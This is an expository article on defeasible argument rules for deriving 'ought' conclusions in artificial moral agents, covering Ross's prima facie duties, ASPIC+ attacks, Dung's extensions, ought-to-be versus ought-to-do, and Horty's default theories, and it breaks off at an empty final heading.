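# Defeasible argument rules for "ought" conclusions in artificial moral agents

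## Background: defeasible arguments and moral conflict

An artificial moral agent is a computer system that makes moral choices under some form of moral guidance. Its designers can supply that guidance by building the machine so that it cannot misbehave. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum because its engineers built it that way, though nothing inside it represents honesty. An explicitly ethical agent contains statements about what ought to be done and a procedure for drawing conclusions from them, and it uses those conclusions to choose its actions. The philosopher James Moor drew this distinction in 2006. Explicit guidance requires a logic of "ought", but it is useful where designers cannot foresee every situation, and it lets a person trace an action back to the rule behind it.

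Defeasible argumentation is one candidate for that logic. A program applies general rules to the facts of a case to build arguments for what the agent ought to do. Each conclusion holds unless a counterargument defeats it. When arguments conflict, the program compares them and determines which it can accept together. Computer scientists developed the method for reasoning with any kind of incomplete and conflicting information. It suits moral reasoning because most moral rules have exceptions that nobody can list beforehand.

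### A promise and an accident

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross described a conflict that has become a standard example. Someone has promised to meet a friend at a particular time for some trivial purpose, and finds that by breaking the promise he could help the victims of a serious accident. Ross thought he would be justified in breaking it, and few readers will disagree. Suppose there is one victim, a stranger lying injured at the roadside. We can easily see that the man should help the stranger, but writing down the reasoning that leads to that conclusion is harder.

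The obvious tool is standard deontic logic, the benchmark formal system for obligation. It adds to ordinary propositional logic an operator O, where O(p) means that p is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists its distinctive principles:

- If O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q).
- If O(p), then not O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Every logical truth is obligatory. (Logicians accept this mostly for convenience.)

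These principles allow obligations to be joined. Let m stand for meeting the friend and h for helping the stranger. The formula m → (h → (m ∧ h)) is a logical truth, hence obligatory. Applying the first principle twice gives O(m) → (O(h) → O(m ∧ h)), so someone obliged to do each of two things is obliged to do both. Now add Kant's maxim that "ought" implies "can", with ◇ for "it is possible that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out a derivation that runs as follows for Ross's case:

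1. O(m), because of the promise.
2. O(h), because of the injury.
3. ¬◇(m ∧ h), since he cannot do both.
4. O(m ∧ h), from 1 and 2 by joining.
5. O(m ∧ h) → ◇(m ∧ h), since "ought" implies "can".
6. ¬O(m ∧ h), from 3 and 5.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. This contradiction depends on the maxim, because standard deontic logic alone allows two obligations that are incompatible only by circumstance. It does produce a contradiction on its own when the obligations are logical opposites, as when someone promises Jones to meet him and promises Smith not to meet Jones. Dropping the ban on such pairs makes matters worse, because O(p) and O(¬p) then combine into O(p ∧ ¬p). Since anything follows from a contradiction, everything becomes obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

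Among philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can", and Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up joining, the principle that two obligations imply an obligation to do both. Giving up these principles is not enough, because a second derivation of a contradiction uses neither. Helping the stranger (h) makes it impossible to meet the friend (m). If whatever an obligatory act necessitates is also obligatory, then O(h) implies O(¬m), which directly conflicts with O(m). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the principles behind this second derivation as harder to give up than those behind the first.

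Abandoning joining also blocks good inferences. Suppose the man ought to visit Tom, and ought to hand over a letter if he visits Tom. Without joining, we can no longer infer that he ought to hand over the letter, even though nothing conflicts with that conclusion. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen therefore finds Williams's complete rejection of joining too crude and makes joining conditional on "ought implies can". This change preserves the conclusion about the letter and blocks the contradiction at line 4. But O(m) and O(h) both still hold, and the man at the roadside has no guidance about which to act on.

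### Prima facie duties

Ross answered that the promise and the injury each establish only a prima facie duty, meaning that the act has a feature that would make it a duty if no other morally significant feature were present. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may prove illusory, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. Many philosophers now prefer the term "pro tanto". They distinguish a pro tanto ought, which rests on one consideration, from the all-things-considered ought, which depends on comparing all of them. On this reading, the O of standard deontic logic expresses only the all-things-considered ought, so lines 1 and 2 of the derivation are stronger than the promise and the injury justify.

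W. D. Ross's provisional list had seven kinds of prima facie duty. Promises create duties of fidelity, past wrongs create duties of reparation, and favours received create duties of gratitude. The others were justice, beneficence, self-improvement and the duty not to injure others, which he thought more stringent than the duty to do good.

Ross's examples show that ordinary judgement treats a promise as a consideration in its own right, so a formalism meant to capture ordinary judgement needs a separate rule for promises. If the only duty were to produce the most good, conflicts could be settled by adding up the good each act would produce, and there would be little need for a logic of competing arguments. But suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, with all other consequences equal. Hardly anyone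 thinks the extra unit settles the matter. Utilitarians answer that other consequences are never equal, because each broken promise weakens general trust. Ross invited them to count that loss, add just enough good on the other side to outweigh it, and ask again. He also imagined two men dying alone together, where a broken promise could damage nobody's trust, and doubted that the duty would lapse. A committed utilitarian can still insist that only the total good matters.

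Ross makes two further points that bear on how to write such rules. First, the man who helps the stranger still has a prima facie duty to his friend. He will feel compunction, and he ought to make it up to the friend somehow. Second, no act is actually right merely because it fits some general description, since further facts can always change the verdict. Ross contrasts this with geometry, where an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it.

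### Rules, arguments and attacks

That comparison marks the difference between two sorts of inference rule. With a strict rule, written →, the conclusion always follows from the premises, as the equal angles follow from the equal sides. With a defeasible rule, written ⇒, the conclusion follows unless a counterargument defeats it. Ross's case needs three defeasible rules:

- Promise rule: the agent promised to do x ⇒ there is a pro tanto ought to do x.
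- Rescue rule: someone is injured and the agent can help ⇒ there is a pro tanto ought to help.
- Verdict rule: there is a pro tanto ought to do x ⇒ the agent ought, all things considered, to do x.

Henry Prakken and Sanjay Modgil developed ASPIC+, a general framework for reasoning with defeasible rules. The modeller supplies a formal language, a record of which statements contradict which, a set of strict and defeasible rules, and a set of premises. Each premise is either an axiom, which arguments cannot attack, or an ordinary premise, which they can. A premise on its own counts as an argument. When the conclusions of existing arguments match the conditions of a rule, applying the rule produces a larger argument that contains them as sub-arguments.

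Chaining the promise rule and the verdict rule gives argument A: the man promised to meet his friend, so there is a pro tanto ought to meet him, so he ought to meet him. Argument B runs in the same way from the stranger's injury to the conclusion that he ought to help. The six-line derivation established that two all-things-considered oughts cannot both hold when the agent cannot do both acts. This supplies two strict rules for the case: if he ought to help, it is not the case that he ought to meet his friend, and vice versa. The modeller needs both rules, because with only the first, B would attack A but A would not attack B, and B would prevail only because a rule was missing.

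ASPIC+ recognises three ways in which arguments attack each other.

An argument **rebuts** another when it contradicts a conclusion that the other reached by a defeasible rule. When extended by a strict rule, B concludes that it is not the case that the man ought to meet his friend, which rebuts the last step of A. A rebuts B in the same way.

An argument **undercuts** another when its conclusion is that a defeasible rule used in the other does not apply in this case. It does not contradict the rule's conclusion. Suppose a passer-by reports that paramedics are already treating the stranger. In argument C, this report supports the conclusion that the rescue rule does not apply to the man with the appointment. C removes his reason to help without giving him a reason not to.

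**Undermining** means contradicting an ordinary premise of another argument. The man looks across the road and sees that nobody is with the stranger. Argument D takes this observation as an axiom and undermines C by contradicting the report on which C depends.

The extra step through a pro tanto ought separates the effects of rebutting and undercutting. When B rebuts A, it defeats only A's final verdict. The sub-argument for a pro tanto ought to meet the friend survives, which fits the compunction and the debt that Ross described. If the friend had phoned to release the promisor, that fact would undercut the promise rule, and the promisor would owe no amends. Ross would probably have preferred a strict promise rule, since he held that promises are prima facie binding by their nature. Jonathan Dancy's work supports a defeasible one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*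 (2003) adapts an example of his in which there is often moral reason not to lie, yet in a game of liar's poker one generally ought to. If a feature can stop counting as a reason altogether, even the step to a pro tanto ought must be defeasible.

A successful attack is called a defeat. In ASPIC+, an undercutting attack always succeeds, while rebutting and undermining attacks succeed unless the attacker ranks below its target in a priority order. The modeller can rank whole arguments directly, or rank rules and have the framework derive the ranking of arguments by comparing either the last defeasible rules used in each argument or all of its defeasible rules and ordinary premises. John Horty's default theories instead rank the default rules that represent reasons, and value-based frameworks rank the values that arguments promote.

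### Which arguments can stand together

Once the defeats are fixed, the contents of the arguments no longer matter. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung showed how to evaluate any collection of arguments as a graph, with arguments as points and attacks as arrows. Where there is a priority order, the arrows are the defeats. Suppose first that the man has no view about whether the promise or the injury matters more. Then A and B defeat each other, C defeats B, and D defeats C. Dung's tests pick out the following sets.

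- A set is *conflict-free* if no member defeats another. Eight sets pass: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends its members, so that whatever defeats a member is itself defeated by some member. This leaves the empty set, {A}, {D}, {A, D} and {B, D}. {B} fails because it has no answer to C.
- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. There are two, {A, D} and {B, D}.
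- The *grounded* extension collects the arguments that nothing defeats, adds whatever those defend, and repeats until there is nothing to add. D enters at once. It disposes of C, but it cannot defend B against A or A against B, so the grounded extension is {D}.

A cautious reasoner who follows the grounded extension concludes that nobody is treating the stranger, but reaches no verdict on which act to perform. A reasoner who uses preferred extensions finds two defensible positions, one for each act.

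Adding Ross's judgement that the injury matters more in these circumstances ranks B above A, so A's attack on B fails. The remaining defeats form no loop, and in a finite graph without loops the grounded extension is also the only preferred one. The table shows each stage as the man learns the facts one at a time.

| Latest fact | Defeats | Extension | He ought to |
|---|---|---|---|
| He promised to meet his friend | none | {A} | meet his friend |
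| A stranger lies injured | B defeats A | {B} | help |
| A passer-by reports paramedics | B defeats A, C defeats B | {A, C} | meet his friend |
| He sees nobody with the stranger | B defeats A, C defeats B, D defeats C | {B, D} | help |

In the second row, a new fact removes a conclusion that the first row supported. Standard deontic logic and similar systems cannot do this, because in them a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. In the third row, A is accepted again because C defeats the argument that defeated A.

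The second row settles the moral conflict, however, only because the modeller ranked B above A by hand. Ross denied that general rules for such rankings exist. He thought that promises and other "perfect" obligations carry a good deal of weight, and that beyond this the decision rests, in Aristotle's phrase, with perception. A fixed order with rescue above promises would give the right answer in the roadside case but the wrong one where the harm is slight and the promise important. So the priority order has to vary with circumstances, and something has to determine how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that calling the duty to save a life the stronger one may add nothing to the verdict that it prevails here. If so, the graph shows the structure of a moral judgement and can be used to check its consistency, but the judgement itself has to come from somewhere else.

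Ranking rules cannot settle every conflict. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which one of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. The same rule supports saving each child, so no ranking of rules can favor either. The two arguments defeat each other, and what follows depends on the choice of semantics. The grounded extension contains neither argument. Each preferred extension contains one, and both arguments support the weaker claim that she ought to save one child or the other, so a reasoner who accepts whatever holds in every preferred extension will accept that claim. Philosophers who deny that real dilemmas exist often say likewise that Sophie's all-things-considered duty is disjunctive. Neither approach captures the view of philosophers who think she does wrong whatever she does. The graph is also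 the same whether neither duty prevails or the agent has merely failed to work out which one does, so it does not record why two arguments are tied.

### Argument schemes and critical questions

One source of these rules is the study of everyday argument. An argument scheme is a template for a common kind of defeasible argument, with slots for its premises and conclusion. The promise rule is one such scheme, with slots for the person and the act. Each scheme comes with critical questions, the standard challenges to that kind of argument, and each question points to a possible counterargument. For a promise, the questions might be whether the person really made it (an undermining attack), whether the other party has released them from it (an undercutting attack), and whether something more urgent now stands in the way (a rebutting attack). A designer can therefore store the questions with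 the scheme and have the program search for facts that would support any of these attacks. The program searches only for attacks that the listed questions cover. If nobody included the question about release, it will never build the undercutting argument, and the agent will keep an appointment that the friend has already cancelled.

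## What an "ought" conclusion says: actions and states of affairs

The promise rule and the rescue rule both conclude that an agent ought to do something. Many moral claims, such as "there ought to be world peace", mention neither an agent nor an action, and a program cannot choose what to do from such a claim alone. *Ought, Agents, and Actions* (Schroeder 2010) shows that a single English sentence can express either kind of claim. In its example, Luckless Larry's parents and siblings have died, his wife has left him, he has lost his job and health insurance, and he has just learned that he has kidney disease. If anyone deserves to win the lottery, Larry does, so in one sense he ought to win it. But if he asks a friend what he ought to do, the friend will not tell him to win the lottery.

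Schroeder gives five features of the "ought" in Larry's question. It bears directly on advice, and knowing the answer settles what to do. An agent who ought to do something in this sense is accountable for not doing it, must be able to do it, and has something close to an obligation to do it. "Larry ought to win the lottery" has none of these features when it means that he deserves to win. An artificial agent needs conclusions with these features because it must eventually stop deliberating and carry out an action within its power.

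The two kinds of claim have different parts, so they need different notations:

- Ought-to-be: OB(X, t) means that state of affairs X ought to obtain at time t.
- Ought-to-do: OD(i, a, t) means that agent i ought to perform action a at time t.

Larry's misfortunes support OB(Larry has won, Friday). His friend's advice might be OD(Larry, apply for free treatment, today). *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) also describes a form between these two, "it ought to be the case for agent i that", which can be written OB(i: X, t). Someone who has promised to be at home at noon has an obligation of this form. The obligation is his, but it concerns where he is at noon and doesn't specify how he gets there.

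### Pro tanto and all-things-considered conclusions

Both notations can express a pro tanto ought or an all-things-considered one. Larry's bad luck supports a pro tanto OB(Larry has won, Friday), and another entrant's bad luck may support a pro tanto OB(she has won, Friday). They cannot both win, so at most one of these oughts can hold all things considered.

The promise rule yields only a pro tanto ought, because its conditions concern only the promise. The verdict rule adds an argument for an all-things-considered ought, but, as in the roadside example, whether that conclusion becomes the verdict depends on how the argument compares with its rivals.

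Some systems have only one kind of ought. In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo write ©(c, l) for "c ought to do l". When an exception outranks a rule in their logic, the program can no longer derive the ought that the rule supported. This is enough to choose an action, but nothing then represents the obligation that the man at the roadside still has to his friend.

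### Reducing ought-to-do to ought-to-be

A logic with one operator is simpler than a logic with two. The philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm gave their names to a proposal that would make OD unnecessary. It holds that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be that the agent does it:

OD(i, a, t) ↔ OB(i does a, t)

If this is right, standard deontic logic needs only a way of describing actions, such as an operator for "Jane brings it about that". The combination can draw fine distinctions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a candle. If it ought to be that Jane does not light the candle, somebody else may still light it. If it ought to be that Jane brings it about that the candle stays unlit, she must also stop others from lighting it, perhaps by locking it in a box. The reduction also works for Larry. It ought to be that he wins,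 but it is false that it ought to be that he brings about his winning, because nothing he can do would guarantee it.

John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) contains the best-known objection. An agent has $5 and can either gamble it or refrain. Refraining leaves him with 5. Gambling leaves him with 10 if he wins and 0 if he loses. Assume that more money is better and that nothing else matters. In the usual semantics, OB(X) is true when X holds in all of the best possible courses of events. The argument then runs as follows:

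1. The best course of events is the one in which the agent ends with 10.
2. He gambles in that course of events.
3. So it ought to be that he gambles.
4. By the reduction, he ought to gamble.

Line 4 is hard to accept, because gambling may lose him everything and he has no information about his chances. The size of the possible loss makes no difference to the argument. *Session 10* (2019), a set of lecture notes on obligation and agency, assigns a value of −20 to losing the gamble and still derives that he ought to gamble, because only the best outcome counts.

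### Comparing actions by their outcomes

Horty's alternative compares whole actions. In the simplest case, where no other agent's choice affects the result, one action is at least as good as another if every possible outcome of the first is at least as good as every possible outcome of the second. The first dominates the second if it is at least as good as the second, but the second is not at least as good as the first. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it, and the agent ought to bring about whatever every optimal action guarantees.

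Gambling has possible outcomes of 10 and 0, while refraining has only 5. Neither action dominates the other, because gambling could turn out better or worse than refraining. Both are therefore optimal, and the agent has no obligation to gamble or to refrain. Paul Bartha, reviewing *Agency and Deontic Logic* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, traces this result to the fact that the agent cannot guarantee the best outcome. A drawback is that the theory would still recommend neither action if the prize were ten million dollars, because neither would dominate.

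When other agents are involved, Horty's method compares actions separately for each thing the others might do. *Session 10* gives the example of a student who does not know whether her examiner will be harsh or lenient. She ought to study because studying is better than slacking under either examiner, even if slacking under the lenient one would turn out better than studying under the harsh one. This reasoning requires cases that do not depend on her choice. Suppose the cases are instead passing and failing, where passing is worth 6 if she slacks and 4 if she studies, and failing is worth 2 if she slacks and 0 if she studies. Slacking is worth 2 more in each case, but studying makes passing more likely. If studying raises her chance of passing from 10% to 80%, its expected value is 3.2, compared with 2.4 for slacking. Horty's definition avoids the mistake of favoring slacking here because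 its cases are the independent choices of other agents.

A different difficulty arises when an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain, but cannot see the coin. A correct bet beats refraining, and a wrong one leaves him with nothing. If the coin shows heads he ought to bet on heads, and if it shows tails he ought to bet on tails, so he can conclude without seeing it that he ought to gamble. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) accepts that conclusion only for an objective ought, which depends on how the coin actually lies. It adds a subjective ought, the kind a machine needs when choosing an action, which depends on which situations the agent cannot tell apart. The agent has no subjective obligation to gamble.

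The gambling case counts against Meinong and Chisholm's reduction only on the assumption that the best outcomes alone determine what ought to be. Some of Horty's critics reject that assumption and keep the reduction. Others point out that very similar problems arise where nobody is acting, which suggests that the fault lies in the semantics of OB.

Schroeder argues against the reduction by comparing active and passive sentences, without relying on any ranking of outcomes. "Bill seemed to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy seemed to be kissed by Bill" are equivalent because "seemed" applies to the whole event. If "ought" always applied to the whole event, "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" would be equivalent too. They can be equivalent when said of two film characters who are made for each other and never meet. But only "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can serve as advice to Bill.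 A defender might reply that "Bill kisses Lucy" can describe either something Bill does or merely something that happens, and that this explains the difference. Schroeder answers that Bill is equally the one doing the kissing in the passive sentence.

His evidence concerns English, and a designer can define operators that English lacks. Still, keeping OB and OD separate is safer, because a designer can add the reduction later as a rule but cannot express the view that the reduction is false in a program that has only OB.

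### From states to actions: the bridge rule

Once OB and OD are separate, an agent needs a way to get from one to the other. Dennis and Perea del Olmo found this step missing when they tried to formalise the debate over vaccine passports. They wrote one rule for the claim that the government ought to enable international travel, and another for the claim that implementing vaccine passports enables it. Their program could not conclude that the government ought to implement vaccine passports. The conclusion of the passport rule is a plain proposition, so the rule can establish only that travel is possible. It can do so only after somebody has implemented the passports, and the government has yet to decide whether to implement them.

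They could have closed the gap with a special rule: if the government ought to enable travel, it ought to implement passports. They thought this artificial. In their medical example, however, they did write such rules by hand, including one from a doctor's obligation to treat a patient to an obligation to examine the patient. A general rule would remove the need to write one for every pair of means and end:

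- Bridge rule: OB(X, t′), and agent i can do a at t, and doing a at t would bring about X by t′ ⇒ pro tanto OD(i, a, t).

If X is "people can travel abroad" and a is "implement vaccine passports", the rule supplies the missing step. Its conclusion is only pro tanto, even when X ought to be the case all things considered, because the comparison that favoured open borders over closed ones did not include the disadvantages of any particular way of opening them.

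The bridge rule has to be defeasible, because at least four kinds of counterargument can stop it.

Suppose that cheap tests at the border would also reopen travel, with less intrusion than passports. This fact is best treated as undercutting the bridge rule's application to passports. If it only rebutted the final verdict, a pro tanto ought to introduce passports would remain, and a government that used tests instead would have something to regret. But that government would owe nobody an apology for not introducing passports. If the tests then proved unreliable, that finding would undermine the undercutting argument and revive the case for passports.

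In *Argumentation-based Normative Practical Reasoning*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues attach a critical question of this kind to their scheme for choosing plans, asking whether a preferable plan is available. In their model, one plan is preferable to another if it achieves the same goals and violates only some of the norms that the other violates. Cost and intrusiveness therefore matter only if the modeller has written norms about them.

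A means can be wrong even when its end is good. Passports, for example, make travellers disclose medical information, so a privacy rule can support a pro tanto ought not to introduce them. That argument rebuts the verdict in their favour, but both pro tanto oughts survive, and a priority order has to settle which prevails. Dennis and Perea del Olmo likewise included obligations on both sides of the passport debate and ranked the rules. For Shams and colleagues, a norm attacks any plan that violates it, and no plan can outrank a norm. The plan survives only if the argument for a goal, or for another norm, defeats the argument for the norm it breaks. So an agent cannot excuse a violation merely by showing that the plan works. A designer who believes that a good end gives no reason at all for some acts, such as torture, can go further and let the nature of the act undercut the bridge rule.

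OB(X, t′) does not specify who should bring X about, so the bridge rule applies to anyone able to do so, including agents who are not responsible for X. It would give a stranger with savings a pro tanto duty to pay Larry's medical bills. The designer can limit this either by listing cases in which X is not the agent's concern and treating them as undercutting attacks, or by replacing the premise with OB(i: X, t′), so that the program needs evidence of responsibility before it can build the argument. When nobody knows who is responsible, the agent acts under the first design, which suits rescues, and does nothing under the second, which suits duties attached to a particular job.

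An obligation of the form OB(i: X, t′) does not always require i to act because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, another person can sometimes fulfil it. For example, a mother who must make sure that her son gets home from school has met her obligation if his grandmother drives him home.

Sometimes no single agent can bring X about. In an exercise from *Session 10*, Rick and Morty can each invite guest A, invite guest B or do nothing. The party is worth 10 if they invite different guests and 2 if they invite the same one. It ought to be that both guests come, but neither man can ensure this alone, so the bridge rule does not apply to either. Horty's method gives each man only the obligation to invite A or B. If both invite A, each has met his own obligation, but together they have failed to meet their joint obligation to invite both guests.

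Dennis and Perea del Olmo want a system that works out which conditions are "needed" to fulfil an obligation. As a minimum, they propose an inference from X → Y and ©(P, Y) to ©(P, X). But X → Y makes X sufficient for Y, not necessary. If passports and tests would each reopen the borders, the inference yields an obligation to introduce each, although either would be enough. To prevent this, the modeller must add strict rules saying that if the government ought to introduce tests, it is not the case that it ought to introduce passports, and the reverse. When neither method is better, the two verdicts then defeat each other, as the arguments for Sophie's children did, but every preferred extension still includes the conclusion that the government ought to introduce one or the other.

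Reasoning from an obligation to its necessary conditions can also go wrong, in a way Arthur Prior described in 1958. Suppose it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed. Jones can help a robbed Smith only if Smith has been robbed. Standard deontic logic makes every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory, so it follows that Smith ought to have been robbed. The bridge rule avoids this result because it concludes only that an agent ought to perform an action still open to him, and the robbery has already happened.

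The agent's choice may also make no difference. If the borders will reopen next month whatever the government does, the goal of reopening them gives it no reason to introduce passports. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* formulates a principle that covers such cases, "ought implies opportunity", under which a state of affairs can be obligatory for an agent only if it is possible but not inevitable. A program that uses this principle can treat X's inevitability as a reason to reject the bridge rule's first premise.

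### Plans and actions that take time

In Dennis and Perea del Olmo's medical example, a doctor ought to examine a patient and ought to obtain her consent. Their program derived both obligations, but its output did not show that consent comes before the examination, or that the obligation to examine depends on the patient's answer. They considered making consent a condition of the obligation to examine. That would have required a separate rule telling the doctor to ask for consent, and the rules would no longer have shown that he has to ask because he ought to examine her. Adding times to the propositions would specify the order, but might make the rules harder for doctors and patients to follow.

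Planning systems represent order and duration directly. Shams and colleagues give each action preconditions, postconditions and a duration. The preconditions must hold from start to finish, and the postconditions take effect when the action ends. A plan is a list of actions with starting times, and their argument scheme recommends a whole plan and lists the goals the plan achieves and the norms it obeys and violates. Recommending whole plans matters because a step may have no value alone. For example, a doctor may have no reason to put a patient through an examination if he cannot treat her whatever he finds.

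Duration also affects the bridge rule, because an action that begins at t and lasts d can bring about X by t′ only if t + d is no later than t′. If people ought to be able to travel by June, and introducing passports would take four months, a government that starts in April will miss the date. For obligations to act, Shams and colleagues' model says that an agent complies if it starts the required action before the deadline, even if it finishes long afterwards. That may suit an obligation to begin an inquiry within a week, but it is a poor test when a patient must be out of danger by noon.

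Whether two obligations conflict can also depend on timing. Suppose a surgeon begins a two-hour operation at noon, and at 12:10 she receives a message requiring her to start examining another patient within thirty minutes. The obligations conflict because she cannot do both at once and the examination must start before the operation ends. If she had three hours to start the examination, she could finish operating first and fulfil both obligations. In the derivation about the promise and the stranger, "He cannot do both" likewise depends on how long helping takes and how long the friend will wait.

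A plan can also reach a good end by passing through bad states. In some deontic logics, only the end state matters, and an action is forbidden if every way of performing it ends in a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these goal norms and contrasts them with process norms, which also apply to the states along the way. An ambulance that drives through a crowded school crossing without hitting anyone may satisfy every goal norm, but it would violate a process norm against endangering children. Shams and colleagues' test for goals has a related weakness. A plan achieves a goal if the goal holds at any moment, so a plan that reopens the borders for a day and then closes them again counts as a success.

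Whether the doctor may examine the patient depends on the patient's answer, and none of this yet captures that. A plan in their model is a fixed sequence without branches, and each action always has the same postconditions. If "the patient consents" is a postcondition of asking, asking always produces consent, and if it is not, no plan can use asking as the step that makes the examination permissible. The doctor needs a plan with a branch for each answer, or a program that rebuilds its arguments after the patient replies.

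## Rules that derive obligations from facts

To rebuild its arguments after the patient replies, the doctor's program needs an exact procedure for deriving new obligations from the new facts. The roadside example had few enough arguments to write out by hand, but with a longer list of rules, the program has to work out which ones apply and which prevail. John Horty developed one such procedure, the default theory, in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and in a book of the same title (2012). It looks for a set of rules that an agent could consistently follow. Defeasible logic, a family of proof systems that computers can run efficiently, instead tests each conclusion separately.

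### Default theories

A default theory consists of background facts, a set of defeasible rules (Horty calls them defaults), and a priority order on the rules. The rules have conclusions such as "wait" or "rescue", with no "ought". The program derives obligations only after it has selected which rules to follow.

Horty calls any subset of the rules a scenario. Whether a rule has force depends on the scenario the agent adopts, because the conclusions of some rules can satisfy or contradict parts of others. Relative to a scenario, a rule is

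- *triggered* if the facts and the scenario's conclusions together imply the rule's condition;
- *conflicted* if they imply the negation of its conclusion;
- *defeated* if there is a stronger triggered rule whose conclusion, together with the facts, implies the negation of its conclusion;
- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains all the rules that are binding relative to it and no others. An agent who adopts a stable scenario has no reason to drop any of its rules or to add another. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, adds a condition because a rule can support itself. For example, if there are no facts, the scenario containing only the rule "someone is in danger ⇒ someone is in danger" is stable, since the rule's conclusion satisfies its own condition, but there is no ground for believing in the danger.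 In a *proper* scenario, the agent must also be able to reach every rule by starting from the facts and applying the rules one after another.

Some theories have no proper scenario. Suppose one rule concludes p unconditionally, and a stronger rule concludes ¬p from p. An agent who follows the weaker rule triggers the stronger one, which defeats it. If the agent then drops the weaker rule, nothing triggers the stronger one, and the weaker rule is binding again. Horty considers whether to ban such loops or accept them.

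### A conflict on a narrow bridge

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use a default theory to guide a simulated delivery agent, which has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. If the agent moves onto a square where someone is standing, that person falls into the water. Anyone in the water eventually drowns unless the agent pulls them out. Suppose that one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the agent's path to the water. The theory for this case contains:

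- Facts: a person is on the bridge (b), a person is drowning (d), and the agent cannot both wait and rescue, ¬(w ∧ r).
- Waiting rule: b ⇒ w.
- Drowning rule: d ⇒ r.
- Priority: the drowning rule ranks above the waiting rule.

The facts alone satisfy the conditions of both rules, so both are triggered in every scenario. The table applies the other definitions.

| Rules adopted | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
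|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | waiting | drowning | no |
| waiting | drowning | waiting | neither | no |
| drowning | waiting | waiting | drowning | yes |
| both | both | waiting | neither | no |

In the last row, w and r together contradict the facts, so every statement follows. This includes the negation of each rule's conclusion, so both rules are conflicted. Only the scenario containing just the drowning rule matches its own list of binding rules.

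Without the priority, neither rule is defeated in any scenario. If the agent adopts only the waiting rule, that rule is binding and the drowning rule is conflicted, so the scenario is proper. The scenario in which it adopts only the drowning rule is proper for the same reason. The agent therefore has two rival scenarios, one in which it waits and one in which it rescues.

The definition of "defeated" has to take the facts into account for the ranking to work here. In Horty's slides, a stronger rule defeats a weaker one only if their conclusions contradict each other regardless of the facts. That is enough when one rule concludes that a bird can fly and another that it cannot. But rescuing rules out waiting only because of where the two people are, so under this test the drowning rule would not defeat the waiting rule, and both scenarios would be proper despite the ranking.

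Horty calls the condition of any triggered rule a reason. The waiting rule stays triggered even when it is defeated, so the person on the bridge is still a reason to wait. This reason has the same role as the pro tanto ought in the example of the promise at the roadside.

### From scenarios to obligations

Each proper scenario has a belief set, which contains everything that follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions. (Default logicians also call it an extension, but it contains statements, whereas Dung's extensions contain arguments.) With the ranking, there is only one belief set, and it contains r, so the agent ought to rescue. When there are several belief sets, Horty offers two ways to derive obligations. On the conflict account, an agent ought to do whatever at least one belief set contains. Without the ranking, the agent then ought to wait and ought to rescue, but it isn't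 true that it ought to do both, since no belief set contains w ∧ r. On the disjunctive account, an agent ought to do only what every belief set contains, so without the ranking its obligation is to wait or rescue.

Taken literally, both accounts also make the facts obligatory. "A person is drowning" belongs to every belief set, so a person ought to be drowning under either account. Baum and colleagues' agent avoids this because it derives obligations only from the conclusions of its rules, which describe types of action.

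Deriving obligations from whole belief sets has an advantage over combining individual obligations. Combining only obligations that are consistent with each other keeps good inferences, such as the one about Tom's letter, but Nair and Horty (2014) show in *The Logic of Reasons* that it can still produce absurd results. Suppose someone has promised Sam to meet him for a drink and promised Melissa not to. If he ought to meet Sam, he ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. This obligation is consistent with the obligation not to meet Sam, and combining the two yields the conclusion that he ought to throw Sam into a canal. A default theory keeps the inference about Tom because the two rules behind it belong to the same proper scenario. It avoids the conclusion about the canal because the promises to Sam and Melissa belong to different scenarios, and the conclusion follows in neither.

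Logicians disagree about which account suits an agent. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) favours accepting what some belief set supports, arguing that the cautious alternative would exclude viable obligations too early. Thomason (2012), in a review of *Reasons as Defaults*, finds both accounts defensible as theories of "ought" but doubts that either is adequate for forming intentions. An agent needs a specific plan, and the elements common to all its options may not form one. Baum and colleagues have their agent pick a proper scenario at random. Horty calls such a choice sensible, though hard to express as a relation between premises and conclusions.

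The disjunctive account can also derive an obligation from conflicting reports that may both be false. In another of Horty's examples, a man should put down a deposit on a yacht only if he will inherit half a million dollars from one of his parents. His brother says that their father is leaving his money to the brother, and their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister says that their mother is leaving her money to the sister, and their father is leaving his to the man. Each belief set implies that he will inherit from one parent, so on the disjunctive account he ought to pay the deposit. But at least one sibling is wrong, and both may be, in which case he will lose the deposit. This objection is weaker in the bridge example, where the two reasons are known facts rather than conflicting reports.

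### Setting a reason aside

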